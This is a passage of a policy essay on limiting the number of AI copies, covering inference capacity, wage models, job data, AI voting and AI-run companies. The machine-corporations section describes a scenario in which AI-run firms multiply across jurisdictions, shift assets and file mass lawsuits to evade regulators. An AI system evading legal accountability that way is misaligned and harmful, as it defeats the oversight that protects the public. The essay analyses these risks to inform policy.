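In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the world's inference capacity to grow 3.4 times per year for a fixed model and context length. It used the growth rate of computing speed because memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory, was growing faster, at 4.1 times per year.

More recent data suggests that capacity for agents is growing faster than that. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined chip sales with measurements of how well each chip runs agentic work, and found that capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold while the chips' eight-bit computing speed grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips handle long contexts better than their FLOP/s indicates, so the number of agents can grow much faster than the number of operations.

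Demand has been growing faster still. Google's token count rose about tenfold in a year, as did the newsletter Exponential View's estimate for all providers. Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens all the software engineers who use AI daily would need if they used it as much as Meta's staff or Apple's heaviest users, some of whom may spend $300 a day on tokens. Together they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. At the longest contexts, the upper figure is eight times what all the Blackwell chips could supply. The chip shortage therefore already limits the number of copies, even without a law.

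The newest estimate, from Li and Bye (2026) in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, is for the end of 2027. They used projected 2025 to 2027 shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that currently limits AI chip production, to calculate how many GB300-equivalent chips manufacturers could build. They then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running simultaneously on the most capable models. If those agents ran all 168 hours of the week, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees working about 40 hours each. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

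The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less computing power per agent. Together, those agents would work as many hours as 8 billion people. The choice of model changes the number of copies by a factor of 11 to 58.

This way of counting is less demanding than the one based on METR's tasks. It counts an hour of an agent's time as an hour of a person's time, whether the agent finishes a week's work in it or makes no progress. The estimate also assigns all the hardware to agents, although developers need much of it for research and training. If a fifth of it ran agents, the top models would supply as many hours of work as 28 to 140 million people. Delays in building data centres could lower the number further.

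There may not be customers for all of these agents. Li and Bye calculate that if AI companies sold even 20 percent of this compute at present prices, they would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion per year. The leading developers' revenue has recently grown fivefold each year, and at that rate it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

That can be consistent with a shortage of chips, because the May figures measure tokens and the October figures measure money. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold per year since 2023. When prices fall that fast, customers can use ten times as many tokens without spending ten times as much. Whether chips will be scarce or idle in 2027 depends on how much more work people find for AI as it gets cheaper, which neither calculation establishes.

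### Who uses the chips

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with a combined power of about 20 million H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the estimate for chips actually in operation is about 16 million, since companies need some months to install what they buy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) breaks down the use by the five largest developers in December 2025:

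| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, or a little under 40 percent of the chips in operation. Smaller developers and companies that run open-weight models probably use much of the rest. Other chips do work that wouldn't normally count as running copies of a model, such as choosing which posts to show on Instagram.

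OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta about a tenth, but that each company's AI lab gets only around half of its parent's compute. Who uses which chips also changes quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from Elon Musk's xAI, a direct competitor.

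OpenAI's figure allows a rough update of the October 2025 estimate. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research. Half of 1.74 million is 870,000, nearly twice the 480,000 in the earlier calculation, so the same arithmetic gives about 13 million worker-equivalents. If OpenAI stopped all research and training, it could reach about 25 million. The hardware to run the "millions of instances" in Amodei's definition of powerful AI therefore already exists, but how capable each instance is remains an open question.

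OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading customers, are still growing faster than the industry. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, and that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold per year. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total capacity, measured in computing power rather than money, has grown about 3.3 times per year since 2022. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. They would then have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. Epoch AI doesn't expect the trend to continue so smoothly, because at that point the two companies could grow only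 as fast as the chip industry.

Manufacturers are adding a lot of capacity. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom, which makes Google's own AI chips, shipped enough of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 to equal 2 million H100s. That is more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

AI compute is distributed very unevenly across countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If a given amount of compute can run the same number of AI workers in every country, most of the world's potential AI workers would run on chips under US jurisdiction.

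### Tasks the copies cannot do

The main objection to all these numbers is that a worker-equivalent exists only for tasks the AI can do, and running more copies doesn't help with the tasks it can't. Epoch AI raised this objection to its own estimate in October 2025. It said that 7 million worker-equivalents did not mean OpenAI could take over the jobs of 7 million people, because GPT-5 would fail at many tasks however much compute it used.

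Models have improved a lot since then. Kimi K2.6, which is roughly equal to GPT-5, scores 152 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, set a record of 174. They also describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. This used to take a skilled specialist, and now anyone with enough chips can run as many copies of the model as they like.

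But this is not yet a general replacement for an employee. *Our latest work* reports that when Epoch AI tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of its staff. Epoch AI is only one employer, and its research work is unusually demanding, so a model could fall short there and still be good enough for many other offices. Still, these were the strongest models on the market, so the result is a good reason not to take "140 to 700 million full-time workers" literally.

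A newer model may need fewer tokens than GPT-5 for an hour-long task, but customers will also give it harder and longer tasks, which tend to need larger contexts and more checking. The number of worker-equivalents per chip could therefore fall even as models improve. But Epoch AI points out that AI systems will be able to do some things no person can, and for those tasks a count of human equivalents understates their capacity.

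Running more copies does not necessarily produce proportionally more useful work. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam doubts that running large numbers of agents in parallel will bring dramatic gains in capability. His doubt matters most for a single hard research problem, where the millionth copy may contribute nothing that the first thousand did not. When work divides into separate tasks, such as answering customers' letters, a million copies can still do a million times as much as one.

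## What would unlimited copying do to wages and jobs?

If an AI model can do a job, every extra instance adds to the supply of labour for that job. Economists have a standard formula for what extra labour does to pay, and Epoch AI applies it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human workers in every task, including physical ones. The formula starts from how much an economy produces:

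$$Y = AL^aK^b$$

Here $Y$ is output, $L$ is labour, $K$ is capital such as factories and roads, and $A$ is the level of technology. In a competitive market, employers pay a worker what one more worker would add to output, so the wage is

$$w = aAL^{a-1}K^b$$

The exponent $a$ is labour's share of income. Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, puts wages at about two thirds of all income in rich countries, so $a = 0.65$ and $b = 0.35$ are reasonable values. With these values, doubling the labour supply with AI copies cuts the wage by about 22 percent if nothing else changes. More capital or better technology can offset the fall:

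| Labour | Ordinary capital | Technology | Change in the human wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | same | same | −22% |
| × 10 | same | same | −55% |
| × 10 | × 3 | same | −34% |
| × 10 | × 10 | same | none |
| × 10 | same | × 2.2 | about none |
| × 10 | × 3 | × 2 | +31% |

In the second row, the economy produces 4.5 times as much as before, but each human worker earns less than half as much. Human wages fall from 65 percent of output to 6.5 percent because nine tenths of all labour income goes to the owners of the copies.

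Which row is closest to the truth depends on how fast copies multiply compared with everything else. Doubling the American railway network would take years of planning and permits, whereas the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months. But AI systems could help build infrastructure and do research, so Epoch AI considers it plausible that wages would hold steady or rise for many years after AGI arrives.

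### Pay falls towards the cost of a copy

Hanson's 1994 article on uploads describes how unlimited copying could drive down wages, using the example of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She might agree if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living, even if it had to start out in debt for its own hardware. Most uploads might refuse such an offer, but a few willing ones would keep copying themselves until pay for contract lawyers fell to the lowest amount any of them would accept. Many of the previous lawyers would then be out of work, although there would be more contract lawyers than ever, a large fraction of them copies of one individual.

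With today's AI models, the owner decides whether to run another copy, so the wage floor is what a copy costs. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a type of job falls to the rent on the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it costs to get two productive candidates to compete for the job.

Current prices give a rough idea of hardware costs. At $4 per million output tokens, and 0.8 to 8 million tokens for a day's work, an instance of Kimi K2.6 costs between $3 and $32 per workday on tasks it can do. Training adds little per copy. If a model cost $500 million to develop and there are a million copies, each copy's share is a one-time $500. Competition could matter more, because a developer with the only model that can do a certain job can charge much more than its costs until a rival catches up.

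In Hanson's 1998 growth model, wages rise at first because computers take over only the few jobs where they have the largest advantage, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. Later, as computers take over most jobs, wages can fall as fast as the price of computers.

In his IEEE Spectrum essay, Hanson compares machines to a rising ocean and human tasks to land. When machines took over much of car assembly in the 1920s, car designers and machinists earned more, while saddle makers and stable hands earned less. So far, the gains have mostly outweighed the losses. But if many jobs require about the same level of ability, they form a plateau, and a small further rise would flood them all at once. If machines took over every task, most people could not live on their wages. Hanson told MIT IDE that people would then have to retire, but that they would be rich collectively. That depends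 on their owning some of the capital.

### Wages measured in compute

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo arrives at almost the same formula but a much more optimistic result. He assumes that AI can eventually do all valuable work if it has enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, is necessary for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as live performance, is valued by people but isn't necessary for growth. In his model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work is still done only by people.

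A person's wage then depends on how much compute it would take to replace that person:

$$\text{wage} = \text{value of a unit of compute} \times \text{units needed to replicate the worker's skill}$$

If it takes fifty chips to replace a nurse in the most demanding part of her job, she earns as much as fifty chips do. People in jobs done only by humans earn less than the compute needed to replace them would earn, since otherwise automating their jobs would be profitable.

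As compute grows, wages stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income tends to zero. Comparing the computing power of the world's AI chips with that of its human brains gives a rough idea of how soon this might matter. Restrepo cites estimates of $10^{15}$ to $10^{18}$ FLOP/s per brain. At the end of 2025, AI chips had a combined speed of about $4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP/s, so the world's 8 billion brains had 200 to 200,000 times as much computing power. If the chips' total keeps growing 3.3-fold per year, it will match the brains' total between 2030 and 2036. Labour could then receive at most about half of all income, provided that AI could do everything by that time.

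Average wages nevertheless end up higher than before AGI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines moving one percent of workers to a zone without AI, where they work as people did before AGI. They would produce as much there as they once earned. If their pay in the AI economy were lower, moving them would increase total output, and an efficient economy would already have moved them. The proof covers only the average, so pay for a particular skill can still fall.

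Restrepo disagrees with Hanson about the rent on hardware, which Hanson expects to fall as factories make more computers. In Restrepo's model, the rent settles above zero because production needs only compute and people, and there is always more worthwhile work for both. Restrepo also assumes that the compute needed to replace a worker eventually stops falling. Until then, a better algorithm alone can cut pay. If the nurse's hardest task needed only twenty-five chips, the ceiling on her wage would fall by roughly half.

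Part of his analysis supports keeping compute scarce for a while. When compute is scarce, firms automate a task only once they can spare the chips, so workers have time to move to other work and total wages rise steadily. When compute is plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as the software is good enough, and pay can jump up or down. Pay for a skill drops suddenly when AI takes over the last task that needed it, which doesn't happen while compute is scarce. But total wages rise under scarcity because compute is growing. In this model, adding compute with the software held fixed never lowers total wages, so a limit that stopped the growth of compute would also stop the growth of wages.

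### When wages keep rising

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) ask how fast automation can go before it hurts workers. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, meaning the compute a machine needs for each. In the model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. The economy needs all the tasks, so plentiful output from the automated ones makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But people also crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, which pushes pay down.

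Wages usually rise at first. In one of the paper's examples, where capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and the tasks depend strongly on each other, wages grow faster and faster until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. They then fall by about 85 percent by the time machines can do about 90 percent. Good wages halfway through automation are therefore weak evidence that wages will stay good.

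Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | shrink by 1% per year and never run out | rise along with output, by about 2% per year |
| Baseline AGI | run out after 20 years | rise slightly, then collapse before the tasks run out |
| Aggressive AGI | run out after 5 years | collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | many disappear quickly, but a long tail remains | collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

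In the two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18 percent per year, so the collapse in wages happens in a booming economy.

In the basic model, wages keep rising only if human tasks never run out and capital accumulates faster than those tasks disappear. With the values used in the simulations, the share of tasks left to people must shrink by less than 18 percent per year, and wages grow fastest when it shrinks by 9 percent. These figures depend heavily on assumptions about saving and productivity, so they are not forecasts. The result also changes if production needs something that investment can't increase, such as land or minerals. If that fixed resource accounts for just 10 percent of production, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about ten years and then decline. Automated research can push wages up, because faster technological progress raises the return on everything,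 including labour.

Korinek and Suh also calculate what a government would do if it cared only about wage growth. In the baseline AGI scenario, it would leave automation alone for 14 years and then slow it down. Wages would grow exponentially instead of collapsing, but output would eventually be only a small fraction of what it could have been.

The policy restricts which tasks machines may do, for example by reserving the work of judges for people. It does not restrict the number of machines, so the argument for it is not an argument for a copy limit. In the basic model, machines are a form of capital, and adding capital never lowers wages if the set of automated tasks stays fixed. A copy limit without any limit on tasks could therefore leave workers worse off.

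In an extension where chips are capital that can be used only for newly automated tasks, the number of copies does matter. The first chips take over some of the work, and wages fall. Once people have left those tasks entirely, further chips make the remaining human work more valuable, and wages rise again. A copy limit would protect wages in the early phase, but if it stayed in place it would also prevent the later rise.

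### Comparative advantage

Economists often respond to fears about automation by arguing that people will find work even if machines do everything better. Noah Smith makes this case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on his blog Noahpinion. For example, a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still employs the secretary, because time he spends typing is time he can't spend on deals. The secretary has a comparative advantage in typing, meaning he gives up less by doing it.

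Smith imagines a unit of compute that can produce either $1,000 of medical consultation or $2,000 of electrical engineering in an hour. A human doctor produces $200 of consultation in the same time. It makes sense to leave the patient to the human, because using the AI would sacrifice $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medicine. The argument works only if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people in the same way. Smith thinks compute is such a limit, since people don't need chips to think.

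A copy limit would impose such a constraint by law. Suppose an instance can produce either $1,000 of computer code or ten letters in an hour. If every permitted instance is busy writing code, using one to write ten letters means giving up $1,000 of code, or $100 per letter. A person who can write ten letters a day could then charge nearly $1,000 for a day's work. If firms can instead run as many instances as they like at $2 an hour, they can get letters without giving up any code. Each letter costs them $0.20, so the person could charge only $2 for the same day's work.

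This is probably the strongest economic argument for a copy limit. But the $100 price depends on how strict the limit is, because the least valuable work that the permitted instances do sets the price of a letter. If the law allowed enough instances to finish all the $1,000 coding jobs and move on to jobs worth $50 an hour, a letter would cost $5. To keep letter writers well paid, the government would have to set a limit so strict that a lot of much more valuable work went undone.

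Smith doesn't think a law is needed for this reason. He argues that AI time will never become cheap relative to its uses, because a society with more AI is richer and wants more from it. That is true only if worthwhile new work appears as fast as new instances do. In Garicano's model (*The Economics of Superabundant AI*, 2025), whether new work keeps appearing depends on the cost of turning a vague need into a problem that an AI can attempt, with the right data and a way to check the answer. A solved problem is worth 1, so an AI that solves 80 percent of problems by itself earns 0.8 on average for each attempt. If creating a problem costs 0.3, firms keep creating them, compute earns the remaining 0.5, and people who save compute also have value. If it costs 0.9, nobody creates new problems, some chips stand idle, and everyone less capable than the AI loses their job.

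Garicano's result also requires that the AI can work without a person. Models were beating radiologists on some benchmarks by 2017, but radiologists' pay and the demand for their work are at record highs because liability and the variety of real cases still keep a person involved. If every job needed a person to take responsibility, even unlimited copies would leave everyone employed, and pay would differ less between the best workers and the rest.

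A more serious weakness of the letters example is that competition would also bring down the price of code if firms could run unlimited instances at $2 an hour. Code that used to cost $1,000 would cost about $2, so a day's letters would still buy one instance-hour of code. This is Restrepo's result on a small scale, since the letter writer's pay would be worth the same amount of compute as before. If AI produced everything people buy, a wage of $2 would not cause hardship.

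But people also buy things that extra copies can't make cheaper, especially housing. A letter writer who pays $50 a day in rent can't live on $2 a day, however cheap code becomes. For people without a job to lose, though, a copy limit mainly means paying $100 for a letter instead of $0.20.

High prices would also encourage cheating. Hanson makes this point about uploads in *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* on Overcoming Bias. If a worker costs $10 a year to create and the market wage is $100, many people will be tempted to run hidden copies. In the letters example, a hidden instance costs $2 an hour and earns $1,000, and the profit from cheating grows the more a copy limit protects wages.

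### Competition for land and energy

Comparative advantage did not keep horses in work after cars arrived. They were still good at pulling things, but Noah Smith points out on his blog Noahpinion that they needed stables on expensive urban land and a lot of human care, and their owners found better uses for both. Smith thinks AI poses a similar danger to people because it could take the energy and land they need. He thinks large farms on the Colorado River already do something similar by using so much of the water that nearby households run short.

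The wage equation can include land as a third input, in fixed supply. Suppose labour has an exponent of 0.6, capital 0.3 and land 0.1. If copies and capital both grow tenfold, wages fall by about 21 percent, and if both grow a thousandfold, wages fall by half. Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth on a fixed supply of land kept most people close to subsistence.

In the past, wages couldn't stay below what a person needs to survive, because people starved and labour became scarce again. Epoch AI argues that with AGI, the floor would instead be the cost of the energy an AI needs to do the same work. Suppose an instance uses one kilowatt-hour to write ten letters, and electricity is the only thing limiting the number of instances. Operators would bid up the price of power until an instance's earnings only just covered its electricity. A person who wrote ten letters would then earn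 just enough to buy one kilowatt-hour, whatever the price in dollars.

Based on benchmark figures for Kimi K2.6, an AI doing one person's work uses between 0.05 and 6 kilowatt-hours per workday, excluding cooling. A person eats about 2.3 kilowatt-hours of food per day, and producing that food takes far more energy and a good deal of land. So for tasks that AI can already do, the wage floor may well be below human subsistence.

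Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if production needs land or energy, because his zone without AI would have to compete for them with everyone else. He adds that AI would help increase the supply of both. Even if it didn't, the total of wages and land rents would still rise, and people own the land just as they own their labour. That higher total would not help a tenant whose wages fell while the rent rose.

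The timing of all this is less clear. Smith expects other bottlenecks to limit compute before energy does, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Epoch AI's essay relies on the fact that technology can't improve forever. Even growth of 1 percent per year would multiply productivity by $10^{129}$ in 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That is a good argument about the very long run, but it gives little evidence about this century. The essay's guess is a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence by 2045, and two in three within a hundred years. The essay also notes that people could still live well on dividends or public support.

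If land and energy are the problem, a copy limit is an imprecise remedy, because a company with a hundred permitted instances could still use as much electricity as it liked for each one. Smith favours some restriction on data centres to leave enough energy and land for people, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. In the economic models, extra copies lower average wages mainly where something other than labour and compute is scarce, so limiting AI's use of that scarce resource is the more direct policy.

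### What has happened to jobs so far

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend, a shortfall of about 4.5 percent. Irwin and Brown (2026) report this in *1m+ missing jobs*, citing *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that employers are mostly holding back on hiring rather than laying people off. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while across the whole economy it barely changed.

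The number of missing jobs depends a lot on the trend chosen. Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, extends the growth rate from 2015 to 2019 for a somewhat different group of industries and gets a gap twice as large. The cause is also uncertain. The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers caution that high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, finds that new research on graduates strengthens the evidence that AI is to blame but does not rule out the correction in tech hiring as a cause.

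The best evidence that AI plays a role comes from *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper that uses administrative records matching workers to employers. In the industries most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, while in less exposed industries it stayed stable. The main reason was a sudden drop in hiring. Changes in interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in employment, but apparently not the sudden drop in hiring. Some of the trends also appear to have shifted earlier, around the start of the pandemic.

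The Census paper finds a large effect on jobs and only a slight one on earnings. Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo, find nearly the opposite in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. Using records of what people ask Claude to do, they find that real wage growth declined by 6.7 percent after 2023 in occupations with heavy AI use, with no detectable effect on employment. Both studies could be right, since the Census paper looks at young workers by industry and Edlich and Slok look at whole occupations. But Edlich and Slok find the largest decline among service workers and none among top earners, which is not what one would expect from a technology that mainly does office work.

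The bank RBC thinks it is too early to speak of a structural break. Output per worker grew by more than 3 percent a year when computers and the internet spread, but the latest annual rate in RBC's analysis is 0.8 percent. If companies were replacing large numbers of employees with AI and producing as much as before, productivity should be growing much faster.

These studies compare jobs by how much of the work AI could do or already does, so they don't measure the effect of copying itself. A firm may hire fewer juniors because one instance makes its senior staff faster, without running a workforce of copies. The timing also fits poorly with the idea that the number of copies caused the drop in hiring. The world's AI computing capacity grew about twentyfold during the ten quarters in the Census paper, but hiring dropped at the start, when the models could do very little by themselves. Employers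 may have been acting on what they expected AI to do.

All the data also come from years when chips were scarce, so they can't show what unlimited copying would do. A better test would keep the model the same and change only the number of instances that firms can run. For instance, researchers could compare firms' hiring before and after a provider cuts its customers' quotas.

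## What would unlimited copying do to political and legal power?

A person who loses a job to an AI model can still vote, sign petitions and go to court. Many institutions give people influence by counting them, and the count is informative only because people are hard to create. Raising a new voter takes about two decades. Anyone who wants ten thousand signatures has to persuade ten thousand people or do the work of forging them. Courts also rely on lawsuits being hard to bring, though they don't count plaintiffs the way elections count voters. Each lawsuit takes money and a lawyer's time.

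AI models remove much of this cost. One instance can write 11,000 short public comments in a day, for about $12 at Moonshot's price for Kimi K2.6. An official who judged public concern by the number of comments could be misled by anyone with a very small budget.

Elections are much better protected against copying than consultations because electoral registers list people. An AI system can't get onto a register by copying itself, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that no AI system has legal personhood yet. A consultation that accepts comments from any email address has almost no protection. Company registers fall in between. Forming a company is cheap, but until recently every company needed a person to run it.

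### Votes for copies

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that if some AI systems had interests that matter morally and became members of society, widely accepted principles would conflict, such as giving every member an equal vote and letting people decide how many children to have. Human societies can keep both principles because human populations grow slowly, whereas software can multiply as fast as somebody pays for the hardware.

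If AI copies could vote, a party in a country with 100 million voters could win every election from then on by paying for 101 million copies of one loyal supporter. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Numbers on this scale are plausible, since Li and Bye forecast 33 to 171 million agents by the end of 2027, and about 155 million votes were cast in the last US presidential election.

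Copying could also dilute public payments. If a government divides a fixed budget equally among all residents, and nine digital minds join for every human, each human's payment falls by 90 percent. The smaller payment might still cover a digital mind's computing costs while leaving a person unable to buy food.

Shulman and Bostrom judge whether restrictions on digital minds would be fair by asking whether people would accept the same restrictions on themselves. If parents could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, most societies would probably limit births, perhaps with quotas or by making parents post a bond for each child's upkeep. And if people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the creator might have to share one vote with the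 copies. If a voter made 999 copies, the original and each copy would have a thousandth of a vote, so copying wouldn't increase the group's voting power.

Vote-sharing would protect elections without limiting the number of copies. But it requires a record of who created whom, and it would seem less fair as copies became less alike. A copy that had lived separately for thirty years could reasonably object to having a thousandth of a vote. A party could also avoid the rule by ordering a million supporters who were all slightly different. Bostrom and Shulman's formulation covers this case because it concerns minds made to order, whether or not they are duplicates. They also suggest limiting the political power of illegally made copies, so that there is less reason to make them.

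This argument applies to elections only once a law gives AI systems the vote. A legislature considering such a law would first have to settle the rules on copying. Whether AI systems could have a moral claim to vote is a separate question.

### Companies that create companies

Company law offers AI systems a more immediate route to legal power. *Human Indignity* (Yampolskiy, 2018) describes a method that the legal scholar Shawn Bayern worked out for American limited liability companies. A person founds a company as its only member, signs an operating agreement under which the company follows a piece of software's decisions, and then withdraws. This may leave the company with no members, but it can still own property, make contracts and hire lawyers on the software's instructions. It can also found more companies and put other software in charge of them.

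Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar whom Yampolskiy quotes, argues that this would make the law harder to enforce. In some places, forming a company takes an hour and costs $70. If copies of the same software run companies in three jurisdictions, each company is a separate legal person, and a court order that closes one doesn't affect the other two. Yampolskiy adds that a company could create another company that carries out an illegal act and then ceases to exist.

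Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, developed this worry in a December 2026 paper on what they call machine corporations, or M-corps. Markovic (2026) reports their main scenario in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. Thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already allows companies organised around software, and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators act against one of them, the group files court challenges all at once and moves whatever assets it can to sister companies and to new companies it founds for that purpose.

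Fines work poorly against such a group. Suppose breaking a rule earns $10 million and carries a 20 percent chance of a $30 million fine. The expected fine is $6 million, so breaking the rule is profitable on average. A human manager would also have to consider prison, but an M-corp would not. Suppose also that the company that breaks the rule owns only $1 million because its sister companies hold the rest of the group's money. It can lose at most $1 million, so the expected fine drops to $200,000. Prosecutors would also have trouble proving intent, since the evidence could be spread over millions or billions of documents recording the software's reasoning.

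People have long used shell companies for the same purposes. With AI, nobody has to be paid to run each shell, and no human operator can be made to testify about it later. But because one instance can run many companies in turn, a copy limit would do little to stop an M-corp from multiplying. Limiting the number of companies would address the problem more directly.

Hoel and Aguirre mainly propose that every company a jurisdiction charters or admits must have a known person who really controls it and answers for its conduct. They also want a national registry of AI agents, a ban on AI reasoning that people can't read, and more liability for developers whose opaque agents cause harm. International standards against money laundering could cut M-corps off from banks. This last measure seems particularly useful because it would reach companies registered abroad. A Marshall Islands company that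 can't open a bank account will find it hard to do much business in Europe, although it might still use cryptocurrency.

The requirement for an accountable human indirectly makes companies scarce again, because one person can credibly control only so many. But people may take money to be the accountable human without controlling anything. Hoel and Aguirre acknowledge this problem but have no solution yet, and they haven't worked out how far one jurisdiction may restrict companies formed in another. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own, but the victim still has to find a defendant.

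*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) gives this risk less weight because governments can dissolve the companies they create. That is a good answer for a single company in its home jurisdiction, but for a large group it depends on whether regulators can dissolve companies as fast as operators form them. A regulator who dissolved ten companies a week would fall behind an operator who formed two a day, and the regulator has to follow a legal procedure each time.

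### The bills in Delaware and Argentina

Delaware is considering a law that would let AI agents manage companies. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) argues that a ban would probably fail, and that AI-run business would move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. It favors giving such businesses a legal form with someone to sue and money to pay damages. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the people proposing the plan are the official who would run it (Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State) and the founder of the company leading its development (Nay, who runs Norm Ai).

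An artificial intelligence company, or AIC, could own property, sign contracts and appear in court in its own name. It would have a single member, who would have to keep it adequately capitalised. The member would owe the AIC's debts only if they failed to provide that capital or used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law. Each AIC would have to keep a log of its activities and tell its business partners that it is a temporary test.

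Delaware's proposed scheme would be hard to flood with copies. The June draft of the state House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) requires a separate application for each use of an AI agent that an applicant wants to test, and a committee with ten voting members decides on each one. Applicants must swear that they can terminate the agent if officials withdraw permission. The draft also exempts the committee's decisions from judicial review under the state's Administrative Procedures Act, which removes one kind of lawsuit that an AIC could use to delay its own closure. The programme ends after 30 months.

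The draft is weaker on human accountability. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the member can be a person or an entity, but the June draft lets only an entity apply, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. The AIC would then answer to another company, which would have to name an individual as its point of contact. That person might have no control over the AIC, so this would not meet Hoel and Aguirre's standard.

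In October, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). In mid-November, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) described the bill as still under consideration, with a big open question about transparency. By early December, the bill had cleared a legislative subcommittee.

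Argentina's government has gone further by proposing a bill to create "non-human corporations", in which human shareholders would be optional. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, finds that even the most autonomous version needs a human legal representative to sign where the law requires a person's signature. It also needs a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at its formation. That liability should discourage a wealthy promoter from founding hundreds of companies, but it would hardly discourage someone who owns nothing and takes a fee for each signature.

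### Would legal rights make AI systems safer partners?

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, think that giving AI systems some legal rights could make people safer. They also helped write the proposal, described earlier, for AI-run corporations with human owners. Mohseni (2026) summarises their argument in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. An AI system with no rights can't rely on any bargain with people, because people can take back whatever they gave it. If it can own property and enforce contracts, it can profit from repeated trade with people, and it would lose those profits by attacking them.

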